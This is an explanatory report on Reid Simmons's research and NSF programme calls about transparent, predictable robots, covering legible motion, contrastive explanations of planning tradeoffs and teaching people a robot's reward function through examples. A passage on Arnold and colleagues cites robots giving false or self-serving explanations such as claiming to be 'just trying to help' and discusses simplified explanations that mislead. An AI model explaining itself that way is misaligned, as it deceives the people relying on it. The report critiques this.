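# Reid Simmons on transparency, predictability and trust in autonomous robots

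## What Simmons asks of autonomous robots

Reid Simmons is a research professor of robotics and computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. He works on autonomous robots, machines that sense, decide and act in the physical world with little or no human control. His joint papers, and a government research programme he helped to start, suggest that a robot working among people should behave as they expect, be able to explain its behaviour, and be able to identify what it cannot do.

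Simmons took his doctorate in artificial intelligence at MIT and came to Carnegie Mellon in 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's profile, *Reid Simmons*, describes two lines of work since then: self-reliant robots that run for long periods in unknown, unstructured places, and social interaction between robots and people, especially through motion, gesture and distance. In an older, undated research statement on Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute page, *Reid Simmons*, he lists some of the robots: Xavier and Amelia, which made deliveries in offices; Nomad, which explored Antarctica; and Bullwinkle, a testbed for Mars exploration. He writes that robots need to plan, recover from unanticipated errors and "reason about their limitations" to operate autonomously for long periods. He also wants robots to follow social rules, such as how to pass someone in a hallway or wait in line. Odd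 movement matters more in an office robot than in a rover working alone, because it surprises the people nearby.

Simmons also spent time as a program director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research in the US. Carnegie Mellon credits him with starting the foundation's Smart and Autonomous Systems programme. The programme's two calls for proposals, from 2016 and 2018, contain the most direct statement of the demands this report examines.

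### The terms, with one delivery robot

In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) imagine a robot that carries a package across ground with patches of mud. The robot loses 1 point for every move and 3 more for crossing a patch of mud. This scoring is its *reward function*, which expresses its goals and tradeoffs as numbers. Its *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation, and here the policy follows from the scores. The robot goes around a patch if the detour adds two moves, because it loses 2 points instead of 3, but drives through if the detour adds four.

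Now take someone who has watched only the first trip. She has seen the robot avoid mud, and the next day it ploughs straight in. The robot's policy is the same on both days, but it has broken her expectation. *Predictability* is the degree to which a robot's behaviour matches what an observer expects of it, so the same robot can be unpredictable to her and perfectly predictable to a colleague who knows the 3-to-1 ratio. (Even the ratio may not be enough. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper from the same line of work, makes the point that people can find it hard to derive the best behaviour from a numerical reward function, particularly one with many terms.)

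*Transparency* is a broader term for the degree to which people can understand what a robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. Lee and colleagues define it as "understandability and predictability", a definition they take from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) use the term differently, to mean that a robot clearly communicates its intentions and goals. This is closer to showing why the robot acts than what it will do next. The delivery robot could provide some of this transparency with a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason for choosing one option over a stated alternative. For example, it could explain that it crossed the mud because going round would have taken four extra moves.

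The last term is *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a robot as much as its ability at the task warrants. If the robot often gets stuck in deep mud, people trust it too much when they send urgent medicine with it after a storm, and too little when they carry every parcel by hand in a dry week. Mazzola and colleagues treat overtrust as a safety risk. Lee and colleagues call transparency "key to calibrating the expectations of developers and end-users".

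### Predictable motion can hide the goal

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that a robot can move as expected without making its purpose plain (this is Kenton Lee, not the Michael Lee of the delivery robot). They distinguished predictability from *legibility*, which is how well an observer can infer a robot's goal from its movement while it is still acting, and called the two "fundamentally different and often contradictory".

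Their case rests on the direction of the inference. Motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal can work out the movement, and legible if an observer who sees part of the movement can work out the goal. Suppose a robot hand is reaching towards a table with a green object and a red one close together. If you know it is reaching for the green one, you expect it to go straight there. If you don't know, you can learn little from the first half of a straight reach, since it would look much the same for either object. Swinging out wide, away from the red object, makes the goal clear early, but nobody would have predicted that movement.

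Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, put this into mathematics. They assume that an observer expects efficient motion, measured by some cost C, such as the length of the path. A path ξ then has the predictability score

exp(−C[ξ]),

which shrinks exponentially as the path gets more costly. For legibility, the observer applies Bayes' rule to the part of the path seen so far:

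P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal).

The path so far is probable given a goal if continuing from here to that goal would make the whole trip only slightly less efficient than going there directly.

An example with invented figures, counting only the shortest way to finish, shows the size of the effect. Two objects are 6 units apart, each 10 units from the hand, and the observer initially considers them equally likely targets. After moving 4 units straight towards the green object, the hand is 6 units from green and about 7.1 from red. A trip to red by this route would be 1.1 units longer than the direct path, while a trip to green would be no longer, so the observer gives green a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.1), about 75%. If the hand instead swings outwards, so that after 4.3 units it is again 6 from green but 8 from red, the extra distance is 0.3 for green and 2.3 for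 red, and the probability of green rises to about 88%. But the whole path to green is now 0.3 units longer, which cuts its predictability score by about a quarter.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on novice users with a simulated point, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human actor, and found that legibility and predictability conflict in practice as well as in theory. Some unpredictability is often necessary to convey intent, but they found that past a threshold, the exaggerated motion confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. To prevent this, they let the robot optimise for legibility only within a region where its motion stays predictable enough.

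The conflict matters to anyone who writes requirements for robots. A requirement for predictable behaviour, taken literally, favours the straight reach, even when a person across the table needs to know which object the robot is reaching for.

### The 2016 and 2018 calls

The NSF programme funded research on what the agency called intelligent physical systems, meaning robots, self-driving vehicles, smart grids and other systems that perceive, communicate and act in the physical world. It excluded pure software. Both calls group the desired abilities into themes. The relevant one here is "cognizant", the agency's word for a system that is aware of its own capabilities, understands its limitations and anticipates its failures.

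In the National Science Foundation's 2016 call, *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)*, a system with this awareness behaves in ways that the people working with it find "understandable", can explain itself, and requests help if it needs any. In its 2018 call of the same name, the agency asked that systems be transparent to their human collaborators, which it explained as "acting in a predictable manner and being capable of explaining themselves".

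Under the new heading of transparency, the 2018 gloss keeps explanation but replaces "understandable" with "predictable". The new wording is easier to test, since an experimenter can ask people what a robot will do next and count the right answers. It is also narrower, because a motion can be predictable and still hard to understand, as the green-and-red example shows. The 2018 gloss covers that case only if the robot's explanations make the motion understandable.

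In 2016, asking for help was also grouped with explanation, as something a robot does because it knows its limits. By 2018 the agency had moved it to "taskable", the theme about carrying out vague instructions, as a way to complete the task. The ability to monitor one's own actions and diagnose problems moved from a 2016 theme called "reflective" to "cognizant" in 2018.

The agency placed transparency under a robot's awareness of its own abilities and limits, rather than under "ethical", where it would have been a duty owed to people, or "taskable", where it would have been a matter of good interfaces. This placement makes sense because a robot that misjudges its own ability will repeat the mistake in its explanations. Both calls give the example of an autonomous vehicle that knows when the conditions, or its own state, rule out self-driving. A vehicle without that knowledge could still explain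 its route fluently, but it could not warn a passenger that it should not be driving itself.

The National Science Foundation put it more strongly in the introduction to the 2018 call, saying that the conduct of autonomous systems in contact with humans "will need" to be transparent as well as ethical. This limits the demand to robots that deal with people, so a rover like Nomad would mostly be exempt. It also puts transparency alongside ethics, although the list of themes separates them. The phrase "will need" comes from a passage about what autonomous systems must achieve before they can deliver their promised benefits, and it sets no legal condition for putting a robot into service. It did not bind applicants either, because the agency told them that proposals need not address every ability on the list. A team could have won a grant under either call without doing any work on explanation.

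Both documents contain a tension between learning and predictability. The NSF wanted systems that "continually adjust their behaviors" as they learn, but a robot that keeps changing is harder to predict. The woman who has worked out how the delivery robot treats mud has to start again if it revises its scores overnight. Neither call offers a way to balance the two demands. It might help if the robot could explain what it had changed, but that is an inference from them, and the agency did not ask for it.

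### How much of this is Simmons's own view

The calls are the agency's text, and individual sentences are not attributed to anyone. Simmons probably shaped the wording, since he is listed first among the five program officers named in 2016 and first among the three named in 2018, and Carnegie Mellon describes him as the initiator. But many people usually work on an agency's call, so his part in the wording is not certain.

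There are few statements in Simmons's own voice. In his research statement, he covers limitations and social rules but does not ask for transparency or predictability. The press quotations that Carnegie Mellon has collected on his profile are about AI degrees, a student workshop and care for older people. In the most relevant one, Simmons says that an AI assistant "has to adapt to the individual", which is about the robot learning about the person rather than the reverse. In June 2018, the NSF held a webinar on the second call, but the webinar's page, *Smart & Autonomous Systems (S&AS) Program Webinar*, lists no speaker and has no transcript. There seems to be no accessible talk or interview in which he makes the whole case.

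The 2024 joint paper is better evidence because Simmons is a named author, with Michael Lee and Henny Admoni, and it includes a sentence about transparency and calibrated expectations. He is also research director of AI-CARING, an NSF-funded institute that develops AI assistance for older adults with cognitive decline and their caregivers. The institute's *Research Projects* page lists three research areas, one of which covers modelling trust, following social norms and "behaving transparently". It is therefore reasonable to say that Simmons holds the position in outline, but it is unclear whether he would endorse the strong "will need" of the 2018 call.

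### The argument, reconstructed

Neither Simmons nor the NSF lays the reasoning out step by step. The following is a reconstruction from the calls and the joint papers.

1. Robots in the open world meet situations that their designers did not foresee.
2. When that happens, the people around a robot must decide whether to rely on it or step in, and bad decisions are costly.
3. People decide this well only if they can predict what the robot will do and can learn its reasons.
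4. So robots that work among people need to be both predictable and able to explain themselves.

The first premise is the safest. The programme was founded on this assumption, and in 2018 the NSF added that most existing systems could not even detect when they were outside their areas of expertise.

Premise 2 is slightly at odds with the programme's aim of autonomy with "minimal or no human operator intervention", because an unsupervised robot seems to have nobody to step in. The likely answer is that other people are still involved. A passenger chooses whether to switch on self-driving, and a nurse chooses whether to hand over the parcel. A robot that reliably recognised its own limits and stopped in time would make some of these decisions for them. Self-knowledge would then partly replace transparency, whereas the calls present the two as complementary.

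The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and "only if" is a strong claim. People ride elevators every day without knowing how the controller picks the next floor, and they are right to, because elevators have a long record of working. A good record might calibrate trust in a robot just as well. Simmons could reply, from premise 1, that a record covers situations like those already met, while the hard decisions come in other situations. That reply is decent, but it supports a weaker premise, that people decide *better* in unfamiliar situations when they can predict the robot and learn its reasons. Experiments can also test this weaker premise.

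It is also unclear whether the argument needs two properties or one. Much of an explanation's value is that it improves later predictions. Once the delivery robot has explained the 3-to-1 ratio, its owner can predict the next trip herself and may never ask again. Explanations serve a separate purpose when a prediction fails, because she then has to find out whether the robot made a sensible tradeoff or has a fault, and its behaviour alone may not show which.

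## How a robot can explain its choices

At Carnegie Mellon, Roykrong Sukkerd, Simmons and David Garlan worked on explanations that show owners which tradeoff their robot has made, so that they can judge whether they agree with it. In *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (2018), they argued that users cannot see the reasoning behind automated planning and so may be unable to calibrate their confidence in it. They published the full method, with a user study, in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020).

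The "MDP" in that title is a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations a robot can be in, the actions it can take in each, the probability of each result and the cost. Planning means finding the policy with the lowest expected cost. In the paper's example, a robot driving through a building has to arrive soon, avoid collisions and keep out of people's way.

### From a cost to a reason

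The designer first names the qualities that matter and records what affects each one. Distance affects travel time, the density of obstacles affects the risk of a collision, and the kind of area (public, semi-private or private) affects how intrusive the robot is. A planner could find the best route from the combined cost alone, but these records let it break that cost down by quality afterwards.

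Next comes the expected value of each quality over the whole trip. Starting from situation s and following policy π, the expected total of quality i is

J_i(s) = Q_i(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × J_i(s′).

The first term is what the next action adds. The second is the average of what later actions will add, with each possible next situation s′ weighted by its probability. If the robot has a 10% chance of one collision on the first stretch and a 20% chance of one on the second, the expected number of collisions is 0.3. The planner minimises a weighted sum of these totals, k₁J₁ + k₂J₂ + …, where the weights k express how much each quality matters.

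A user can understand minutes and collisions but not an intrusiveness total of 7, so the robot reports how often each degree of intrusion occurs, for example "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2 locations".

The planner then looks for alternatives. For each quality, it solves the problem again, requiring that quality to improve by a set amount, and finds the best overall plan that meets the requirement. The alternatives are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan is better on one quality without being worse on another. If nothing can improve a quality, the robot reports that its value is already the best possible. Requiring only a tiny improvement may produce a near copy of the original plan, so Sukkerd and colleagues suggest a larger target that the alternative may miss at a penalty.

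Finally, the robot fills in a template explaining that another plan would improve certain qualities by given amounts but worsen others by given amounts, and that the gain "is not worth" the loss. In one example, the robot turns down a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If nothing else differs between the routes, a listener can infer that the robot treats a collision as at least as bad as 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 minutes of delay.

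In a hypothetical example, route A takes 10 minutes and disturbs one person, while route B takes 14 minutes and disturbs nobody. If the robot counts a disturbance as 3 extra minutes, A totals 13 and B totals 14, so it takes A. It explains that it could have disturbed nobody, but that this was not worth 4 more minutes. A user who counts a disturbance as 6 minutes gets 16 for A and 14 for B, so she prefers B. From this explanation, she learns that the robot's values differ from hers and that it isn't lost or broken.

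She doesn't know how much they differ. The explanation shows that the robot would accept a delay of at most 4 minutes to avoid a disturbance, but it would read the same if the robot's limit were 1 minute. A second user, whose limit is 2 minutes, also disagrees with the robot, but he wouldn't find out from this trip because he would choose A too.

### The 2020 user study

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. They recruited 106 people and excluded 7 who gave invalid answers, which left 49 in a control group and 50 who received explanations. Each participant got a price list to use as their own preferences, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether each of three robot delivery plans, drawn on building maps, was the best available at those prices. The plan was the best in half of the scenarios, and in the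 others the researchers had generated it from different priorities. Everyone saw the plan's expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and the explanation group also saw one to three alternatives with their gains and losses.

Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). At one point Sukkerd and colleagues say that participants who received explanations were 3.8 times "more likely" to be correct, which overstates the effect because odds are not probabilities. Their fitted model implies that explanations raised a typical participant's chance of answering a typical question correctly from about 68% to 89% when the plan suited the price list, and from about 44% to 75% when it did not.

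The 44% is below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Without an explanation, people tended to accept plans that were wrong for them, and they were as confident about those plans as about suitable ones. Explanations improved people's answers and raised their confidence by a moderate 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from this. The control group had to find other routes on the map themselves, so the benefit may come from seeing the alternatives rather than from the robot's stated reason. A third group that saw the alternatives without the "not worth" sentence would have separated the two effects. The participants also knew their prices to the dollar, but few people could say how many minutes a disturbance is worth to them. An explanation might help them work it out, or it might nudge them towards the robot's figure.

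### How much to leave out

Many policies can't be shown on a map the way a single route can. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) considers models that may contain hundreds of thousands of situations, where explaining every action would be tedious or even infeasible. It proposes explaining only the "critical states", in which the choice of action greatly affects how well the robot does.

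By 2019, Avrunin, Rosenthal and Simmons had proposed an algorithm that shortens a full explanation of a robot's policy. The shorter explanation approximates the true policy but is easier to remember or understand. The algorithm is based on coverage, which is roughly the share of the policy that an explanation accounts for.

Suppose the delivery robot from the mud example has a policy covering 100 situations, again with invented figures. In 80 there is no mud and it goes straight, in 15 it goes round the mud, and in 5 it drives through because the detour is too long. A full explanation has to include the scores and the lengths of the detours. "I go straight, but round any mud" is far shorter and gives the right action in 95 situations. "I go straight" is even shorter and gives the right action in 85, the 80 without mud and the 5 where the robot drives through it. A designer could keep shortening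 the explanation until coverage fell below some chosen level.

An experiment by other researchers gives only partial support for shorter explanations. For *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), they used an expert's spoken account of an autonomous system's behaviour to generate explanations at several levels of detail. The results of their online study with operators favoured explanations that gave several possible reasons in few words. This supports cutting words more than it supports cutting cases, which is how the mud explanation got shorter.

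### Accuracy against simplicity

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, set a stricter standard. They argue that explanations for social robots must be "accurate representations of the system's actual operation and objectives", because people decide what to do next based on them. A description that merely fits the behaviour is not enough. They illustrate this with an old example from philosophy, in which you can infer a flagpole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. They especially criticise a robot that claims to be "just trying to help" when nothing in its software represents helping, and call such explanations "crass and manipulative".

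They accept, however, that no explanation can include every cause, that a person in a hospital room cannot wait for a software audit, and that a robot need not explain each turn it makes in a hallway. So they allow short explanations but not false ones. For example, "I usually go round mud" is true and hardly longer than "I go round any mud", which is false in 5 situations out of 100.

Even the true version can mislead. Suppose the 5 exceptions include the only trips on which the robot carries medicine. The owner hears "usually", assumes the medicine will stay clean, and hands it over. A simplification misleads when the missing part would have changed what the listener did. Coverage does not measure this if it counts every situation equally, so an explanation with 95% coverage can mislead while one with 60% does not. The obvious fix is to combine the two approaches and keep every case in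 which the choice matters a great deal, however rare.

Simmons and his co-authors have a good reply to a demand for more detail. The goal is for the listener to have accurate expectations of the robot, and a complete explanation that she half remembers may serve that goal less well than a short one that is right 95% of the time. This argument is strongest for general briefings, before she has seen the robot do much. It is weaker when she asks about one particular trip, because the robot then has only one choice to explain and little reason to approximate.

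The contrastive method does fairly well by the stricter standard, because the explanation uses the same costs that the planner minimised. The template's phrase "I decided not to do that" is questionable, because it suggests that the robot considered the alternative and rejected it, whereas the method finds alternatives by solving a separate problem once it has the plan. Arnold and colleagues want an explanation to match how the robot arrived at its action at the time, though they accept counterfactuals as part of a causal account. The comparison is still true as a counterfactual, since the planner would have chosen the alternative if it had cost less. "That would cost more by my priorities" would be safer wording.

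The choice of alternatives is a bigger problem. Take three invented routes: 10 minutes with three disturbances, 12 minutes with two, and 20 minutes with none. A robot that counts each disturbance as 1 extra minute picks the first. If the designer has set the target at no disturbances, with a heavy penalty for missing it, the explanation offers only the 20-minute route as an alternative. A user who counts each disturbance as 3 minutes gets a total of 19 minutes for the robot's route and 20 for the alternative, so she concludes that the robot chose well. She is wrong, even though every number she received was correct, because the 12-minute route she never saw totals 18. Letting users ask for a specific alternative would help, and Sukkerd and colleagues mention that the target could come from a user's query.

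Arnold and colleagues also object to reward functions, which in their view leave a robot's objectives implicit. They prefer rules written in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". Their example is a shopping robot with two rules, to leave the shop with as many objects as possible and never to leave with anything it has not bought. The second rule has a higher priority, so no number of objects can justify a theft. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one quality can outweigh a loss in any other, so enough saved minutes would justify any intrusion. Naming the qualities answers the complaint about implicit objectives, and a contrastive explanation can alert people to a trade-off they find unacceptable, but it cannot stop the robot from making that trade-off. Arnold and colleagues also use weights for rules of equal priority, so the contrastive template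 would suit that part of their system.

### Robots run by learned models

All of this assumes a planner with named qualities and weights, which many newer robots lack. *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models of Robot Behavior* (Sheidlower, Aronson and Short, 2024) describes the prevalent approach to general-purpose robots as training a single "generalist policy" that turns observations into actions. Researchers have also begun to run robots with general-purpose AI models. *RUIBench* (2026), for instance, cites a controlled study of "GPT-6 robot-use agents".

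Engineers could still use part of the method with such a robot. They could run it in simulation, count the minutes and disturbances, and compare its route with others. But they could not give the reason for its choice, because the model has no explicit weight for a disturbance. The explanation "it was not worth 4 more minutes" would be a guess that fits the behaviour. A language model can write a fluent summary of a robot's goals from records of what it did, but Arnold and colleagues reject this kind of after-the-fact interpretation.

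Another option, which Simmons has worked on recently, is to have a language model write a policy that people can read. In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), a user teaches a simulated racing car with spoken-style instructions and demonstrations. The language model picks out the relevant features, describes in English how they should be connected, and turns the description into code. The demonstrations then set the numerical weights. The system shows users the English description as a summary of the car's strategy. One participant's summary gave a desired speed of 25 near a sharp corner and 85 when no corner was near, and used a variable called "border" for sharp corners. The participant then asked for maximum speed when border was below 0.4, and the new code contained that threshold.

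Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 34 people, half of whom trained an ordinary neural network from demonstrations alone. Under normal conditions on the training track, both groups' cars did about equally well, with average speeds of 51 and 50. On ten new tracks, the cars trained with instructions were faster by about 8 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 14.4), but their teachers had rated the car's prospects on new tracks about the same as the other group did. The summaries were evidently useful for giving instructions, but there is no sign here that they helped people predict how the car would do on new tracks.

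The summary also omits the tradeoffs that a contrastive explanation is meant to convey. It covers the structure of the policy and some constants, but the tradeoffs depend largely on weights that the car learns from the demonstrations. If a user asks the car to "go fast" but drives slowly herself, it learns her slow speed as "fast", and a summary that uses the word would mislead her. Zhu and colleagues call the feedback "still very primitive". Their car also received tidy data on its speed, heading and the road ahead, but a physical robot would first have to extract such features from its sensors.

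To use the contrastive method in full, a robot would need a language model that supplies the qualities and an explicit planner that weighs them. Simmons describes something close to this in his profile on the AI-CARING website. He and his colleagues have used language models to provide the initial knowledge for a cognitive architecture, which is software built on a theory of how the mind works, and people can then correct the models' mistakes. Those corrections would also matter for the robot's explanations, because if the language model left disturbances off the list of qualities, the robot could accurately explain how it traded time against collisions without mentioning the people it had disturbed.

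## How people learn to predict a robot

A contrastive explanation covers one choice at a time. Michael Lee, Simmons and Henny Admoni have worked on a more general method, in which the robot shows a person a few chosen examples of its behaviour and she infers its reward function from them. If her inference is roughly right, she can predict what the robot will do in places where she has never seen it.

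People often infer what others value from how they behave, and use that to predict what they will do. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a manager who sees a new worker arrive on time every day, infers that the worker values punctuality, and expects the worker to be on time for other work events. *Inverse reinforcement learning* makes this kind of inference computationally, by finding the reward function that would produce the observed behaviour. *Machine teaching* looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead a learner to the right answer, given an assumption about how the learner reasons.

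### What an example rules out

If μ counts what happens along a path (steps taken, patches of mud crossed) and w holds the points for each, the path's score is w · μ. A robot that always takes the best path must have chosen one that scores at least as well as any alternative from the same starting point:

w · (μ_shown − μ_alternative) ≥ 0.

Each alternative gives one inequality of this kind, and any weights that violate it cannot be the robot's.

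In an invented example, each step carries a penalty of 1 and crossing mud carries an unknown penalty, m. The robot walks 2 extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, so m is at least 2. Later it crosses a patch rather than walk 4 extra steps, so m is at most 4. A viewer who has drawn both conclusions can predict that the robot will take a 1-step detour but cross the mud to avoid a 6-step one. She can't predict what it will do if the detour is 3 steps, because a robot with m = 2.5 would cross and one with m = 3.5 would go round. The 3-step detour is therefore a more useful next example than the other two, since either choice would halve the remaining range for m.

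With more than two quantities, the range becomes a region of possible weights. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling every weight doesn't change any decision. The 2021 paper measures how informative an example is by how small a region it leaves.

### The most informative examples taught people no better

The obvious way to teach people to predict a robot is to show them the examples that rule out the most explanations of its behaviour. Lee, Admoni and Simmons tested this with 54 people, who watched videos of a simulated robot in three small grid worlds and then drew the best path in six new layouts of each world. Plain shapes and colours represented features such as mud, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about those features.

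People who saw the most informative examples drew the best path 61% of the time, compared with 65% for moderately informative examples and 67% for the least informative. These differences could easily be chance, but the theory predicted the opposite order. Participants also rated the examples that should have been most informative as the least informative. They had seen only two or three examples per grid, and people, unlike algorithms, may need to see the same point more than once.

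A second study, with 108 people and five examples per grid, tested the order and appearance of the examples. Going from easy to hard, which teachers call scaffolding, worked no better than going from hard to easy. People got 45% of the hard tests right when successive examples looked alike and had little clutter, compared with 31% when successive examples looked different and had more clutter. Appearance made no detectable difference on easier tests.

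### Examples chosen against expectations

A flaw in the 2021 calculation may explain some of this. It compared the robot's path only with paths that departed from it by one action and then continued in the best way. Nobody would expect some of those paths, such as one that avoids the mud at first and then goes through it anyway.

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the same three researchers compared the robot's path with paths that a learner might expect. Their program samples reward functions that the learner might think the robot has, works out the path each one implies, and picks the example that would narrow the learner's beliefs the most. In the illustration, someone who has seen the robot take only a 2-step detour around mud may think mud is so bad that the robot would take a 4-step detour too. Seeing the robot go straight through the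 mud instead corrects that belief.

They tested this on 216 people and excluded 4 as outliers. The new examples raised the share of correct paths from 37% to 44% on hard tests but lowered it from 90% to 83% on easy ones. There was no significant difference overall, and people reported more mental effort with the new examples. Introducing the robot's priorities a few at a time had no detectable effect, perhaps because each task had only three.

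The researchers suspected that the first few examples differed too much from what people expected. Because the list was fixed in advance, its pace could not be adjusted for anyone who got lost.

### Testing the learner along the way

Lee and colleagues therefore added tests in 2024. The robot gives a short lesson, for instance on the upper and lower limits of the penalty it assigns to mud, and then asks the learner to predict its path in a new layout. If she is wrong, it shows her the right path beside her own, then a simpler example aimed at her mistake, and then tests her again. If she fails that test too, the robot gives her only tests and corrections until she succeeds.

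To choose examples for her, the program has to estimate what she believes. It uses a *particle filter*, a large collection of guesses, or particles. Each particle is a complete set of weights she might have in mind, with a number for how plausible it is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are just five particles, with m at 1, 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 8, all equally plausible. After she sees the 2-step detour, the program rates the guess of 1 as less plausible than the others but keeps it, since she may have missed the point. Next, in a test with a 4-step detour, she predicts that the robot will go round. That makes sense only if she thinks m is at least 4, so 5 and 8 become more plausible and the rest less so. The program now has reason to show her the robot crossing mud to avoid a long detour.

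Every so often, it replaces implausible guesses with new ones near the plausible guesses. It resets the filter if an answer contradicts nearly all the guesses.

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people for the user study and analysed data from 204, in three groups of 68. The "open" group saw examples chosen in advance by the 2022 method. The "partial" group also took a test after each lesson and saw corrections, and the "full" group also got the remedial examples and tests. All three groups had the same median number of examples and tests, 11 for a delivery task and 22 for a harder task with a skateboard. Everyone then predicted the robot's path in six new layouts per task.

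The study measured regret, defined here as the reward the robot would lose by following the person's predicted path instead of the best one. Regret averaged 0.42 in the open group, 0.29 in the partial group and 0.24 in the full group. The headline 43% reduction compares the full group with the open group, which was taught using the team's own earlier method, not with a group that had no teaching. The partial group did not differ significantly from the open or full group.

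Most of the gain came from the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. In the delivery task it fell only from 0.21 to 0.16. One wasted step in that task adds about 0.21 to the regret under the paper's weights, so the average error shrank from about one step to about three quarters of a step.

Lee's doctoral thesis (2024), *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, which Simmons and Admoni supervised, reports that scoring each prediction as simply right or wrong produced no significant results, so the team used regret as a finer measure. That choice was reasonable, but they made it after seeing the other result, so the 43% deserves somewhat less confidence. There is good evidence that people's mistakes became less serious by this measure, but not that people made fewer of them. An owner planning deliveries may care mostly about how serious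 the mistakes are. Someone standing in a corridor needs to know which side the robot will pass on, even if passing on the other side would add only one step to its path.

People in the full group also did not feel they understood the robot better than the others did. One of them wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong."

### Showing examples or stating the weights

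A second study in the thesis tested a much simpler approach, telling people the robot's reward weights. One group saw the weights in a bar chart with exact values, which stayed on screen throughout. Another group got the full teaching method, and a third got both. Each group again had 68 people.

| Group | Average regret | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.66 | 4.21 |
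| Full teaching | 0.24 | 3.65 |
| Both | 0.22 | 4.19 |

The people given only the weights felt that they understood the robot, but they predicted it worst, especially in the skateboard task, where their regret averaged 1.07. They rated their understanding before the final tests, so they had not yet found out how hard it is to turn weights into a path. Adding the weights to the teaching did not significantly improve predictions, but it made people feel that they understood more.

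The weights-only group went straight from the information page to the final tests, while the other two groups first worked through a long series of examples and practice tests. Some of the advantage of teaching may therefore come from practice at the task rather than from the choice of examples. Lee also seems to have reused the fully taught group from the previous study, since its averages are the same in both. That would make the groups less comparable than if all three had been recruited together.

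The thesis also cites a contrary result from Sanneman and Shah, who found that stating the weights worked better than a different method of choosing examples. Lee thinks the best method depends on the task, and that bare numbers become less adequate as tasks get more complex. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2025) have since published a journal paper on combining examples with stated weights, *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication*.

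### Wrong examples and mixed groups

School pupils sometimes learn more from correcting a wrong answer than from seeing another right one. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) applies this idea to teaching people a robot's policy. The study, which became public in August 2026, builds on the papers by Lee, Admoni and Simmons. Admoni and Suresh Kumaar Jayaraman advised it, and Simmons was neither an author nor an adviser.

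Narayan took the curriculum from the 2024 study and changed the practice tests. A control group predicted the robot's path as before. A self-explanation group also wrote down their reasoning, and an erroneous-example group saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and then gave the correct path. The wrong paths were errors that participants had commonly made in the earlier study. Of the 39 participants, 30 came back for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

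The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct paths, regret, change between the two tests, rated improvement or mental load. According to the abstract, the findings nevertheless suggest better retention. This claim is based on a trend in which the two new groups improved slightly by the second test while the control group got worse. Only 8 of the 13 people in the self-explanation group returned for the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40, so this study does not refute the idea.

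All these methods teach one person at a time, but a robot in a hospital or warehouse has to deal with a team. *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), by Jayaraman, Steinfeld, Admoni and Simmons, took up this problem, and the four continued the work in *Understanding Robot Minds* (2024). Their approach combines estimates of what each member knows into an estimate of what the team knows. In the mud example, if one nurse has narrowed m to between 2 and 4 and another hasn't realised that mud carries any penalty, the 3-step detour is ideal for the first but may baffle the second. Starting again with the 2-step detour wastes the first nurse's time.

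### Movement as a second route

A visitor who meets a robot in a corridor has had no training with it and has to predict what it will do from how it moves. Simmons and Heather Knight have studied expressive motion, in which the way a robot moves conveys something about its state. For example, a delivery robot might move faster when it is late or slow down when it is uncertain of its route.

Hesitation conveys different information from the teaching studies. If the visitor sees the robot hesitate at the edge of the mud, she may realize that it is about to change course, but she won't learn how long a detour it would accept tomorrow. The hesitation also helps only if she reads it correctly, and she could take the same slowing down for caution, a flat battery or politeness. To test this, an experiment would have to ask people what the robot was going to do next, as well as whether it seemed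 hesitant.

### Does predicting a robot mean understanding it?

The results so far come from simulated robots in tiny worlds, with layouts of 10 and 24 squares in the 2024 study. The researchers told participants which things affected the score, leaving them to work out only how much each one counted. The robot never slipped or misread its surroundings, and its priorities never changed. With a real robot, a viewer might have to discover that wet floors affect its route, and decide whether an odd turn reflects a preference or a faulty sensor.

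The inequality also assumes that a fixed set of weights explains everything the robot does. A robot run by a neural network might walk 4 extra steps to avoid mud on one trip and cross it to save 2 steps on the next. The first choice requires m to be at least 4 and the second requires it to be at most 2, so no value fits. The contradiction would show that the weight on mud does not fully explain the robot's choices, but the method could not identify what else affects them.

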